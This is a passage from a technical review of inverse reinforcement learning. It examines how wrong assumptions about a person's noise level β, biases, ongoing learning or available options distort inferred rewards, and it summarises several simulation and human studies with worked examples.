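β and the rewards enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product, so behaviour cannot distinguish a person with weak preferences who chooses carefully from one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. This also holds for long sequences of actions, because doubling every reward leaves the best course of action the same and so doubles every Q-value. It holds under maximum causal entropy too, where doubling the rewards and halving β doubles the soft Q-values and leaves their product with β unchanged.

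An analyst who assumes the wrong β can still correctly infer the product of β and the reward. The inferred reward is then the true reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. For the seven choices of a and three of b, the best-fitting product is log(7/3), or about 0.85, so the inferred difference in reward between a and b is 0.85 divided by the assumed β.

Hypotheses A and B don't allow this adjustment because they fix the difference at exactly 1 in one direction or the other, so β affects the confidence instead. Under the Boltzmann model, p/(1 − p) is e^β and q is 1 − p, so the odds of A against B are exp(4β), where 4 is the number of a's minus the number of b's.

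| Assumed β | Odds for A | P(A) | Rise in P(A) per unit of β | Best-fitting difference if its size is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 163,000 | 0.99999 | 0.000025 | 0.28 |

Given the same ten choices, the analyst favours hypothesis A at every positive β, but may be mildly inclined towards it or practically certain of it, depending on β.

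Suppose instead that the difference can have any size in either direction, and the analyst puts a flat prior on it. The probability that a is worth more is then 0.91 at every β, because changing β only rescales the inferred difference. With a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which makes large differences unlikely, the probability rises with β, from 0.68 at β = 0.25 to 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.90 at β = 3. So β affects the conclusion about which option is better only to the extent that the prior contains information about the size of the difference.

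The slopes in the fourth column of the table shrink quickly as P(A) approaches 1, but the logarithm of the odds is 4β, which rises by 4 per unit of β in every row. Near certainty, P(A) has almost no room to rise, so its slope is small even when the evidence is changing a great deal. Raising β from 1 to 1.1 barely moves P(A), yet it cuts by a third the probability that the person values b more. The right scale for measuring local sensitivity therefore depends on the purpose. If wrongly choosing a and wrongly choosing b are equally harmful, the slope of P(A) is good enough. If one mistake is a thousand times worse than the other, small probabilities matter and the log-odds are the better guide. The gap between the two slopes also widens as the record grows. With 70 choices of a in 100, the slope of the log-odds is 40, while the slope of P(A) at β = 1 is practically zero.

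### When a wrong β does no harm

Many uses of an inferred reward do not depend on its scale. An agent that maximises expected reward needs only the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the demonstrator model leave this ranking intact. They considered an algorithm that has seen enough behaviour to know the demonstrator's policy exactly, and that returns some reward function that would produce this policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to an error if the returned reward function is guaranteed to have the same policy ordering as the true one. They proved that the Boltzmann model is robust in this sense to any error in β, and to no other error.

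The proof starts from the three kinds of change to a reward function that preserve the policy ordering. We can multiply the reward by a positive constant, add γh(s′) − h(s) for any function h of the state (as in the examples of partial identifiability), or move reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The last two changes have no effect on Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it. So an analyst who wrongly assumes a particular Boltzmann model still gets the ordering right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β. Skalse and Abate proved the matching result for maximum causal entropy, where the analyst can be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus.

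"No other error" is a claim about guarantees. For any other kind of departure from the model, including errors about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, there is at least one true reward function for which the analyst will rank some pair of policies wrongly. The analyst may still rank every pair correctly for the reward function the person actually has.

Skalse and Abate also considered the less demanding goal of identifying the best policies without necessarily ranking the others correctly. The Boltzmann model achieves this if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. How much more often doesn't matter for this goal, so the guarantee still holds when β changes from one state to the next.

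### One β throughout

The stronger guarantee applies only when β is the same in every state, though β may depend on the person's reward function as a whole.

Suppose a person chooses between a and b when rested and between c and d when tired. Option a is worth 1 more than b, and option c is worth 2 more than d. The person's β is 3 when rested and 0.5 when tired, so β times the difference in value is 3 for the first choice and 1 for the second. An analyst who assumes β = 1 on both occasions therefore infers that a is worth 3 more than b, and c only 1 more than d. The inferred best policy is still correct, because it picks a over b and c over d. But a system that can provide only one of a and c will provide a, and the person loses 2 when they could have lost only 1. The same error occurs if the system learns from a careful person and a careless one and assumes the same β for both. The careful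 person's preferences look stronger than they are, and the system gives them too much weight.

### A reward space with every size in it

If the true β is a quarter of the assumed one, the analyst needs to be able to infer a reward a quarter of the true size. The theorem still applies to a restricted set of reward functions, but only if some reward in the set reproduces the observed behaviour under the assumed β. A set that fixes the size of the reward usually contains no such reward.

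In the example with A and B, this did not affect the ranking, but only because the two hypotheses are mirror images. The ranking can change with two less symmetrical candidates that have equal prior probability. Under the first, a is worth 3 more than b, and under the second, it is worth 0.5 less. The record is again seven a's and three b's. With β = 0.25, the odds are about 3 to 1 that a is worth more. With β = 1, they are about 3.5 to 1 that *b* is worth more, even though the person chose a most of the time. At β = 1, someone for whom a is worth 3 more should choose it 95 percent of the time, so three b's in ten choices would be very unlikely. They are more likely to come from someone who is nearly indifferent.

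More data would not help here. If the first candidate is true and the person's β is 0.25, they will keep choosing a in about 68 percent of cases, and an analyst who assumes β = 1 will become more and more certain that b is better. The analyst infers the reverse of the person's actual preference because of an error in the noise level alone.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include a similar condition in their analysis of a wrong β. They study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and most of their results assume that the learner knows the expert's β. In an appendix they drop this assumption. An expert with a different β is equivalent to one with the assumed β and a rescaled reward, provided that the rescaled reward is still within the size limit that the learner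 places on rewards. The learner's eventual loss then has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is bounded by a term proportional to

(true β / assumed β − 1)²

and no number of demonstrations removes it. An error of 10 percent in either direction makes this factor about 0.01.

A permanent loss is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, even though both results apply with unlimited data and a reward space that has room for the rescaling, because the two results count different things as a loss. Villin and colleagues judge policies by reward plus an entropy bonus, whose weight depends on the assumed β. The size of the inferred reward therefore affects how much reward the system will give up for randomness. For example, suppose that a is worth 1 more than b and the person's β is 0.5. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 0.5. A system that keeps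 the entropy bonus will then take a 62 percent of the time, when by its own standard it should do so 73 percent of the time. The error in β causes no loss for a system that simply takes the better option, because it still takes a every time.

### Short records

Both results concern the long run. With little data, the analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each choice, and overestimating β is then worse than underestimating it.

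A careless person with β = 0.25 who values a more than b by 1 takes a only 56 percent of the time, so b has the majority in nearly a quarter of all records of ten choices. In those records, an analyst who assumes β = 3 is more than 99.7 percent sure that the person values b more. With the correct β, the analyst would be only 62 percent sure after six b's and four a's. If instead the person has β = 3 and the analyst assumes 0.25, the person takes a at least nine times out of ten in 92 percent of records. The analyst then reaches the right answer but is too cautious, with P(A) at 0.88 or 0.92.

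Ghosal and colleagues give a general argument for this asymmetry. If a choice is worse than the best available one by Δ under the true reward, the Boltzmann model with that reward gives the choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). For Δ = 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 but 0.007 at β = 5, so an analyst who assumes a high β may nearly rule out the true reward because of one mistake. By contrast, the best of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward, whatever β the analyst assumes, so observing that choice once can count against the true reward by at most a factor of n.

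They also make the stronger claim that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a is worth 1 more than b and the person chooses a, that choice is more likely under a reward that makes a worth 3 more. But the asymmetry does not depend on this claim, and it showed up clearly in their simulations.

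### Simulated people with a known β

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward function gives a number to each colour. The simulated people provided three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration they moved across the grid, in a comparison they chose the better of two routes, and in an emergency stop they decided when to halt a moving robot.

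The experiment compared three ways of setting β. The default method assumed β = 1, the oracle method used the true value, and the fitted method estimated β in a separate calibration phase. In that phase, the simulated person pursued four reward functions that the learner already knew and gave five pieces of feedback on each. Each method then inferred an unknown reward from only five pieces of feedback. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards, all of the same overall size, so it could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. The theorem's conditions do not hold in this experiment, both because the record is short and because the reward's size is fixed.

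The measure of success was regret, scaled so that 0 means the learned policy is as good as the best policy for the true reward and 1 means it is no better than random movement. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the default method had considerably higher regret than the fitted method, which did about as well as the oracle. When they were less noisy, so that the default underestimated β, all three methods had similar regret. The calibration phase estimated β very accurately, with mean errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops.

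In a second set of simulations, the people were biased as well as noisy, so no value of β described them correctly. Some were short-sighted, some judged a route mainly by its most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about where their moves would take them. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret with the first two biases but made no difference with the third. When a simulated person had the first two biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 for an oracle given the true biases. Fitting β helps here because it counts the bias as extra noise and so gives the person's choices less weight. Consistent with this, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought results for short-sighted people closer to the oracle's, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

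Ghosal and colleagues also examined why fitting works for some biases and not for others. The β that best describes a short-sighted person is about the same across reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards also works for unknown ones. For an optimist, the best β varies much more with the reward. But a good fit is not enough. With a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model could imitate the short-sighted person almost perfectly, yet the fitted method still did worse than the oracle. The model imitated this person equally well under nearly all the candidate rewards, so there was no way to identify the true one.

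In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a Bayesian method designed for larger problems. They tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, which ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour. They ran each combination on grids with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random repetitions, then compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. Slight underestimates of β did better overall than overestimates, as in the earlier simulations. With few demonstrations, the learner even did better with a β below the true value than with the true value.

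The advantage of deliberately underestimating β is surprising at first. If the prior and the demonstrator model are correct and the computation is exact, no wrong β can improve the average result by the standard the analysis optimises. The advantage therefore probably comes from something else, such as an approximation error that a lower β happens to offset, or a measure of success that differs from what the method optimises. This is a practical reason to lean towards a low β when data are scarce, but it does not show that people are noisier than they seem.

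### A separate β for each kind of feedback

People may find it much easier to say which of two routes is better than to steer a robot along a good one. If so, a learner that uses a single β for both kinds of feedback will give too much weight to the demonstrations or too little to the comparisons. The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the learner should ask for.

Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when people were noisy (low β) and demonstrations were more informative when people were fairly rational (high β), even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. In a small example they solved exactly, the switch came at around β = 1. Demonstrations can be informative because the person picks one route out of all possible routes, but a noisy person with that much freedom will often do one of the many things that reveal little about their values.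 A comparison can leave those out and offer only two options that differ in a revealing way. However, the learner has to guess which difference matters to the person. If the guess is wrong, the person doesn't care about either option and the answer is worthless. In a problem with many possible differences, this drawback can outweigh the advantage.

An error in β can therefore lead a learner to ask the wrong question as well as to misinterpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the learner the correct β for only one of the two steps. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct β mattered mostly for choosing questions, because it led the learner to ask for comparisons. The default underestimated β for comparisons, which did little harm to the interpretation.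 In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The learner correctly asked mostly for demonstrations even with the default, but treated them as much more reliable than they were, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers. Underestimating β is thus a safe policy for a learner that receives feedback passively, but less so for one that chooses its own questions.

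### Real people

Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the comparison between the default and fitted β with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant saw five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the participant did not press a key in time. Participants had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how long each route spent on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to a participant's feedback on the other four and then inferred the fifth, which made 35 trials.

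Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). For comparisons there was no significant difference (p = 0.34), because participants answered almost perfectly and the exact β hardly mattered. We would expect this pattern from the simulations, but the study had only seven participants and their 35 trials are not independent, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The difficult controls also guaranteed that β = 1 would describe at least one kind of feedback poorly.

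The calibration phase is the larger obstacle to using this method elsewhere. The researchers had told the participants which colours to value, so they knew the reward and could divide it out of the observed product of reward and β to find β. Outside an experiment, the analyst rarely knows what a person values before watching them. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β by averaging over the possible rewards instead, but then β and the reward are learned from the same behaviour, and only the prior can separate them.

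## What do experiments with biased demonstrators show?

An analyst who uses the wrong β misjudges how often a person makes mistakes, but no value of β can fully describe a systematic bias, which shifts the person's choices in a consistent direction. Researchers have used simulations to measure how much such biases distort the inferred reward, and two of the most detailed studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the inferred reward worsens only gradually as the model of the person becomes less accurate. The studies disagree largely because they measured different things.

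### Eight changes to one equation

The Bellman equation for Q-values also provides a way to compute them. A planner starts from any guess at the value V(s) of each state, meaning its highest Q-value, and repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, and P is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. After enough repetitions the values stop changing, and a rational person takes whichever action achieves the maximum.

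Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator by changing one part of this update at a time. Each change has a number that sets its strength.

| Departure from rationality | Change to the update | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum | Higher β: fewer errors |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P | n above 1: chance seems weaker than it is |
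| Optimism or pessimism | P · exp(ω[r + γV]), rescaled, replaces P | Positive ω: good outcomes seem likelier |
| Loss aversion | log(1 + gain) replaces gains, and −c · log(1 + loss) replaces losses | Higher c: losses weigh more |
| Attention to peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV | α near 1: only the best moment of the whole route counts |
| Heavy discounting | A smaller γ | γ near 0: only the next reward counts |
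| Short horizon | Only h repetitions of the update | Nothing beyond h steps counts |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV | Higher k: stronger preference for rewards now |

With n = 2, for example, a person with an 80 percent chance of ending up where they intend behaves as if the chance were 94 percent.

### Worse than no evidence

The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two next states. Three of the states gave a reward when the simulated person left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner then computed the exact posterior over all 64 candidates.

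Exact computation matters because approximation errors can be larger than the effect under study. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how people plan. They found that this could work better than assuming the wrong model of planning, but that the approximate planner it required reduced accuracy by far more than the better model improved it.

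Chan and colleagues scored the posterior by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. The log loss is 0 for a learner that is certain of the true reward, and log 64, or about 4.16, for one that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely. A learner with a correct model of the person can't have an average log loss above 4.16, but one with a wrong model can, because it may become confident in a false reward.

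When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 for demonstrators who had other biases, log loss rose so much that keeping the prior could be better than updating on the demonstrations. This increase was also far larger than the differences in log loss between correctly modelled biases.

In a second environment, a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann-rational person would make this trip only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. The learner therefore infers that the top reward can't be much larger, although the trip contains no information about the top reward's size.

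Some of the damage may come from the choice of β = 10 rather than from the Boltzmann form, because fitting β helped with some biases in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. Chan and colleagues did not fit β to each biased person, so their results apply to an analyst who picks a fairly high β in advance and keeps it.

Their results for imperfect corrections are more encouraging. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The learner also did significantly better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed heavy discounting but the person had a short horizon, or the reverse. Both models describe someone who neglects the distant future, so this suggests that a rough account of short-sightedness can be enough. It does not show what happens if the learner corrects for short-sightedness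 in a person who is actually an optimist.

### How a bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal *more* about their reward than a rational person can, if the learner models the bias correctly. On the grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer cell is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer cell if it is worth 1 and ignores it otherwise. They get less reward, but the learner can tell from their route whether the nearer cell is worth anything. Similarly, an optimist walks past the hole towards whichever reward is larger, in places where a rational person steps away from the hole in either case.

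In the random environments, every departure except loss aversion led, at some strength, to a lower log loss than rationality did. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and random error at β = 10. Despite its name, the illusion of control with n below 1 means that the person underestimates their control. At n = 0.1, someone with a 90 percent chance of one outcome behaves as if the chance were about 55 percent. Because the comparison used the best strength of each bias, it does not establish that biases of the strength found in real people are informative.

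How much biased behaviour reveals about someone's reward depends on what the learner already knows about them. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal a reward completely when rational behaviour reveals nothing. In their proof, one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73 percent of the time if θ is 1, 88 percent if θ is 2 and 95 percent if θ is 3, so a long enough record identifies θ. But if the learner doesn't know β, a frequency of 88 percent could equally mean that θ is 1 and β is 2. The learner therefore needs to get β from another source to identify θ.

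In the driving experiment, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping to a target speed. The learner had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping that speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Measure | Driver plans 3 steps ahead | Driver plans 5 steps ahead | Driver plans 7 steps ahead |
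|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of estimated and true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from acting on the estimate | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely candidate weights, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead barely improved on this, because that driver merged between the two cars under every candidate weight. Drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. With a three-step horizon, the log loss was close to log 2, the same as after ruling out half of the candidates.

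The last two rows come from a different method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true reward weights, and the best possible return is 1. These rows show that the accuracy of the estimated reward doesn't always match the quality of the resulting policy. At seven steps, the estimated reward was far from the true one, but acting on it gave a return of 0.856. At three steps, the estimate was nearly perfect, but the return was lower than at five. We shouldn't rely much on the exact values, because Chan and colleagues tested this method on only one true reward and started its search at the correct answer to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere.

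One proposal is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. This would help only if the trained behaviour closely matched the assumed model, and the experiments did not test it with people.

### Small biases and gradual errors

In simulations, Hong and colleagues started with a person whom the learner's model described exactly, then gradually increased one bias. They measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed action probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. This divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The learner returned the single reward that made the behaviour most likely, and the reward error was the squared difference between this estimate and the true reward.

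Three of the environments were 8-by-4 grids with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. In one experiment, the simulated person underestimated this chance and so headed for the goal even when the safer waypoint was the better choice. In the other, the person discounted the future too heavily and so preferred the waypoint. A learner that doesn't account for these biases can attribute the behaviour only to the goal's value, so it overestimates that value in the first case and underestimates it in the second.

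In all three grids, reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence, as one of the paper's theorems predicts under certain conditions. The divergence also predicted reward error better than the size of the bias did. For example, the same false belief about unintended moves caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour more there.

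Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the horizontal position of the pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much sideways acceleration the engines would produce and landed short. Others had not finished learning the game because the researchers stopped their training early. The researchers used records of 10,000 observations for each pilot.

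To include real biases, Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play a version with simpler controls, and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner first modelled the imitation policy as a near-optimal pilot. The researchers then gradually mixed the imitation policy itself into the learner's model, and the reward error fell as that policy's share increased.

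This is good evidence that a small error in the model need not ruin the inferred reward, but it is a favourable test of what happens as models improve, because mixing in the correct policy moves the model straight towards the truth. In practice, a psychologist improving a model might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could increase the reward error. The imitation policy also averages ten people and may not describe any one of them.

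### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The choice between a and b can show how much the measured error depends on the measure used. Suppose a is worth 1 more than b to a person, but a bias makes the person choose as if b were worth δ more than it is. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and does not account for the bias. We can measure the error in the style of Hong and colleagues, by having the learner estimate the difference in value from a long record of choices and then computing the squared error. Or we can measure it in the style of Chan and colleagues, by giving the learner two equally likely candidates, that a is worth 1 more or that b is, and computing the log loss after a typical record of 100 choices.

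| Bias δ towards b | Choices of a in 100 | Squared error of the estimate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.25 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 2.25 | 24 |
| 2 | 27 | 4 | 46 |

As the bias grows, the squared error increases smoothly from the start. The log loss stays near zero while the bias is small, then jumps once the bias is strong enough to reverse the person's usual choice. A record twice as long would double the log loss in the last two rows but leave the squared error unchanged, because log loss penalises a learner for being confidently wrong, while squared error is calculated from a single estimate with no confidence attached.

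Squared error also has an upper limit in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, whereas log loss has none. On the grids, the true value was 3 and the permitted range was 1 to 4, so the squared error could not exceed 4. The position of the landing pad was on a scale from 0 to 1, so its squared error could not exceed 1.

The studies also differed in how strong the biases were. Hong and colleagues increased each bias from zero, which corresponds to reading the table from the top down. Chan and colleagues included people who ignored everything beyond the next few steps, and these people belong nearer the bottom of the table.

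The experiments also differ in how many rewards were unknown. In Hong and colleagues' grids, the learner knew the value of the waypoint, so a bias could only raise or lower the estimated value of the goal. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, three rewards were unknown. A learner can then explain a biased route by assigning a high value to a state that the person passed through for some other reason, and can be wrong about several states at once.

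When a system acts for a person, a gradual rise in reward error can cause a sudden loss. In the example, the system picks a while δ is below 1 and b once δ is above 1, so the person loses nothing until δ passes 1 and then loses the full difference between a and b. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They measure the error in the reward itself because a small disagreement about the reward could lead to a large loss in an unknown future environment.

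### People who are still learning

A bias may also fade as the person gains experience. Someone new to a task will explore, make mistakes and change their mind, and an algorithm that assumes settled behaviour may misinterpret this. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested this on a slippery 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards. The simulated person began without knowing what any action was worth and updated their estimates after each trip.

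When the learner treated this person as Boltzmann-rational with fixed behaviour, the probability it gave the true reward, averaged over 150 runs, was little higher than the prior of 4 percent, even after 181 trips. A posterior has usually settled on a few candidates after so many trips, so the learner was probably confident in a wrong reward in most runs rather than still uncertain. Early trips misled the learner most, and inference from later ones improved as the person's behaviour approached what the model predicted. Giles and Chan see this as justifying the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them.

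A roughly correct model of how the person learns helped a great deal in inferring the reward. The model includes a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the person's estimates depend on the whole rest of a trip and how much on the next step alone. When the true number was 0.5, the algorithm gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent for any assumed number from 0 to 0.8. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that, for fixed biases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough.

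People who are still learning can also reveal preferences that experts cannot. Suppose that two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random, so the choice of button makes no difference. An expert knows this, so we cannot infer from their presses which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan extended this idea to four reward functions that they had constructed to produce identical behaviour once a person has finished learning. An observer could never tell these rewards apart by watching an expert, but with β = 5 the inference algorithm eventually identified the right one with certainty by observing a beginner. Some of the partial identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning therefore comes from assuming that the person has nothing left to learn.

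Hong and colleagues found much milder effects from unfinished learning in Lunar Lander than Giles and Chan found in their simulations. Hong's pilots had already stopped learning and behaved consistently, so the demonstrations reflected one imperfect policy. Giles and Chan's simulated people kept changing their behavior while the algorithm observed them, and their earliest trips were close to random.

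More recent tests concern a simpler setting, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns from the payouts. An observer sees the picks but not the payouts. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, do not try to recover what the machines are really worth. They infer how much better the person currently *believes* one machine to be than another. For their main family of simulated players, the probability q of picking a machine is

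q = v( (m − κ) / s )

where m is the player's estimate of the machine's average payout, s is the player's uncertainty about it, v is an increasing function, and κ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The observer can turn this round to get m = κ + s · v⁻¹(q). Subtracting the results for two machines removes κ and leaves the believed difference. The uncertainty s depends only on the player's prior and on how often they have tried each machine, so the observer can calculate it without seeing any payouts.

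In simulations with four machines, an observer who used the wrong function v made errors, but they stayed bounded. Errors in the assumed prior did the most harm early on and then faded. If the payouts have a variance of 1, a player with a prior variance of 1 has a variance of 0.091 after trying a machine ten times, and a player with a prior variance of 4 has 0.098. By then the player's experience outweighs the prior, so the observer's mistake about the prior hardly matters, whereas a mistake about the player's habits does not fade in this way.

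The method stops working once the player has settled on a favourite, because picking the same machine nearly every time gives almost no indication of whether the player considers the others slightly worse or much worse. It also needs good estimates of the player's choice probabilities. In the main simulations with estimated probabilities, Petriconi and colleagues obtained these from blocks of 500 to 2,000 picks during which the player did not update at all, which people are unlikely to do. Even a perfect result would only show what the player believes about the machines. A player who abandons the best machine after some bad luck will appear to prefer another one, and a system designed to help that player needs information about the bad luck.

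### Options the person never considered

So far, the learner has always known which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) dropped this assumption in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and holds fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

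The error comes from the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the flashy pack is the only option, the shopper buys it with probability 1 whatever they value, so the purchase provides no information about their values. If the robot adds the cheaper pack to the sum, it treats the same purchase as evidence that the shopper prefers the flashy one. Suppose that the shopper values one pack 1 unit more than the other, that the robot initially considers either preference equally likely, and that β is 1. After one purchase, the robot assigns a probability of 73 percent to a preference for the flashy pack, and after ten, it puts the odds of that preference at about 22,000 to 1. The correct probability is still one half, so a longer record makes the robot's error worse. Formally, this shopper is like the diner who always orders the item at the top of the menu.

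Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The robot was given the value of the goal but had to infer how much the person minded lava or long routes. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot assumed they had chosen from a different set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that was given the real set. It can be negative, because a mistaken assumption about the set sometimes happens to bring the robot's estimate closer to the truth. Each row of the table covers 24 randomly generated cases.

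| Sets that contain the best route | Assumed set compared with the real one | Mean regret | Robot's typical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 | Too high |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 | Too low |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 | Too high |
| Only the assumed set | Larger | 0.228 | Too low |
| Only the assumed set | Partly overlapping | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half of the total for all 24 cases.

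In such a case, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. Every route the robot assumes was available is shorter and crosses less lava than the chosen one. The person therefore appears to have picked the worst route, and the robot infers that they like lava and long routes, which is the opposite of the truth. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the peanut shopper, who bought the worse of the two packs the robot assumed were available.

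The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and if either set is equally likely to be the real one. Real errors are unlikely to be balanced in this way, because people often overlook options but seldom have options that an observer with a full list would miss.

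They suggest that a robot should assume a large set of options, which makes the disastrous outcome in the last row less likely. This seems sensible when the real set is also fairly large, but the peanut example shows that it can fail when the person noticed only one thing. A large assumed set also makes it harder for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. If a person does something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect the error at once and switch to some safe behaviour, but this will happen less often the more options it assumes.

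Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets don't realistically model what people overlook, so they added one case based on a plausible human habit. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the task and considered only routes that finished there. The robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's demonstration was long and crossed lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666. Nothing was wrong with the person's values or with how they planned among the routes they considered.

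### Real people

In a simulation, the experimenter can set the true reward, but the results depend on the kind of person the experimenter imagined. Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person one bias of constant strength, from a list that the learner could also use. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described yet. In simulation, it is often enough for the learner to assume the right kind of bias, but we can't tell from this whether any bias on the current list is the right kind for a given real person.

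We also cannot learn from simulations how strong people's biases are. In the example with a bonus of δ on option b, a system that tries to pick the better option still does so when δ is 0.5, but picks the worse one when δ is 1.5. We would have to study people to learn which value is typical, and the answer may differ between choosing a lunch and choosing a pension.

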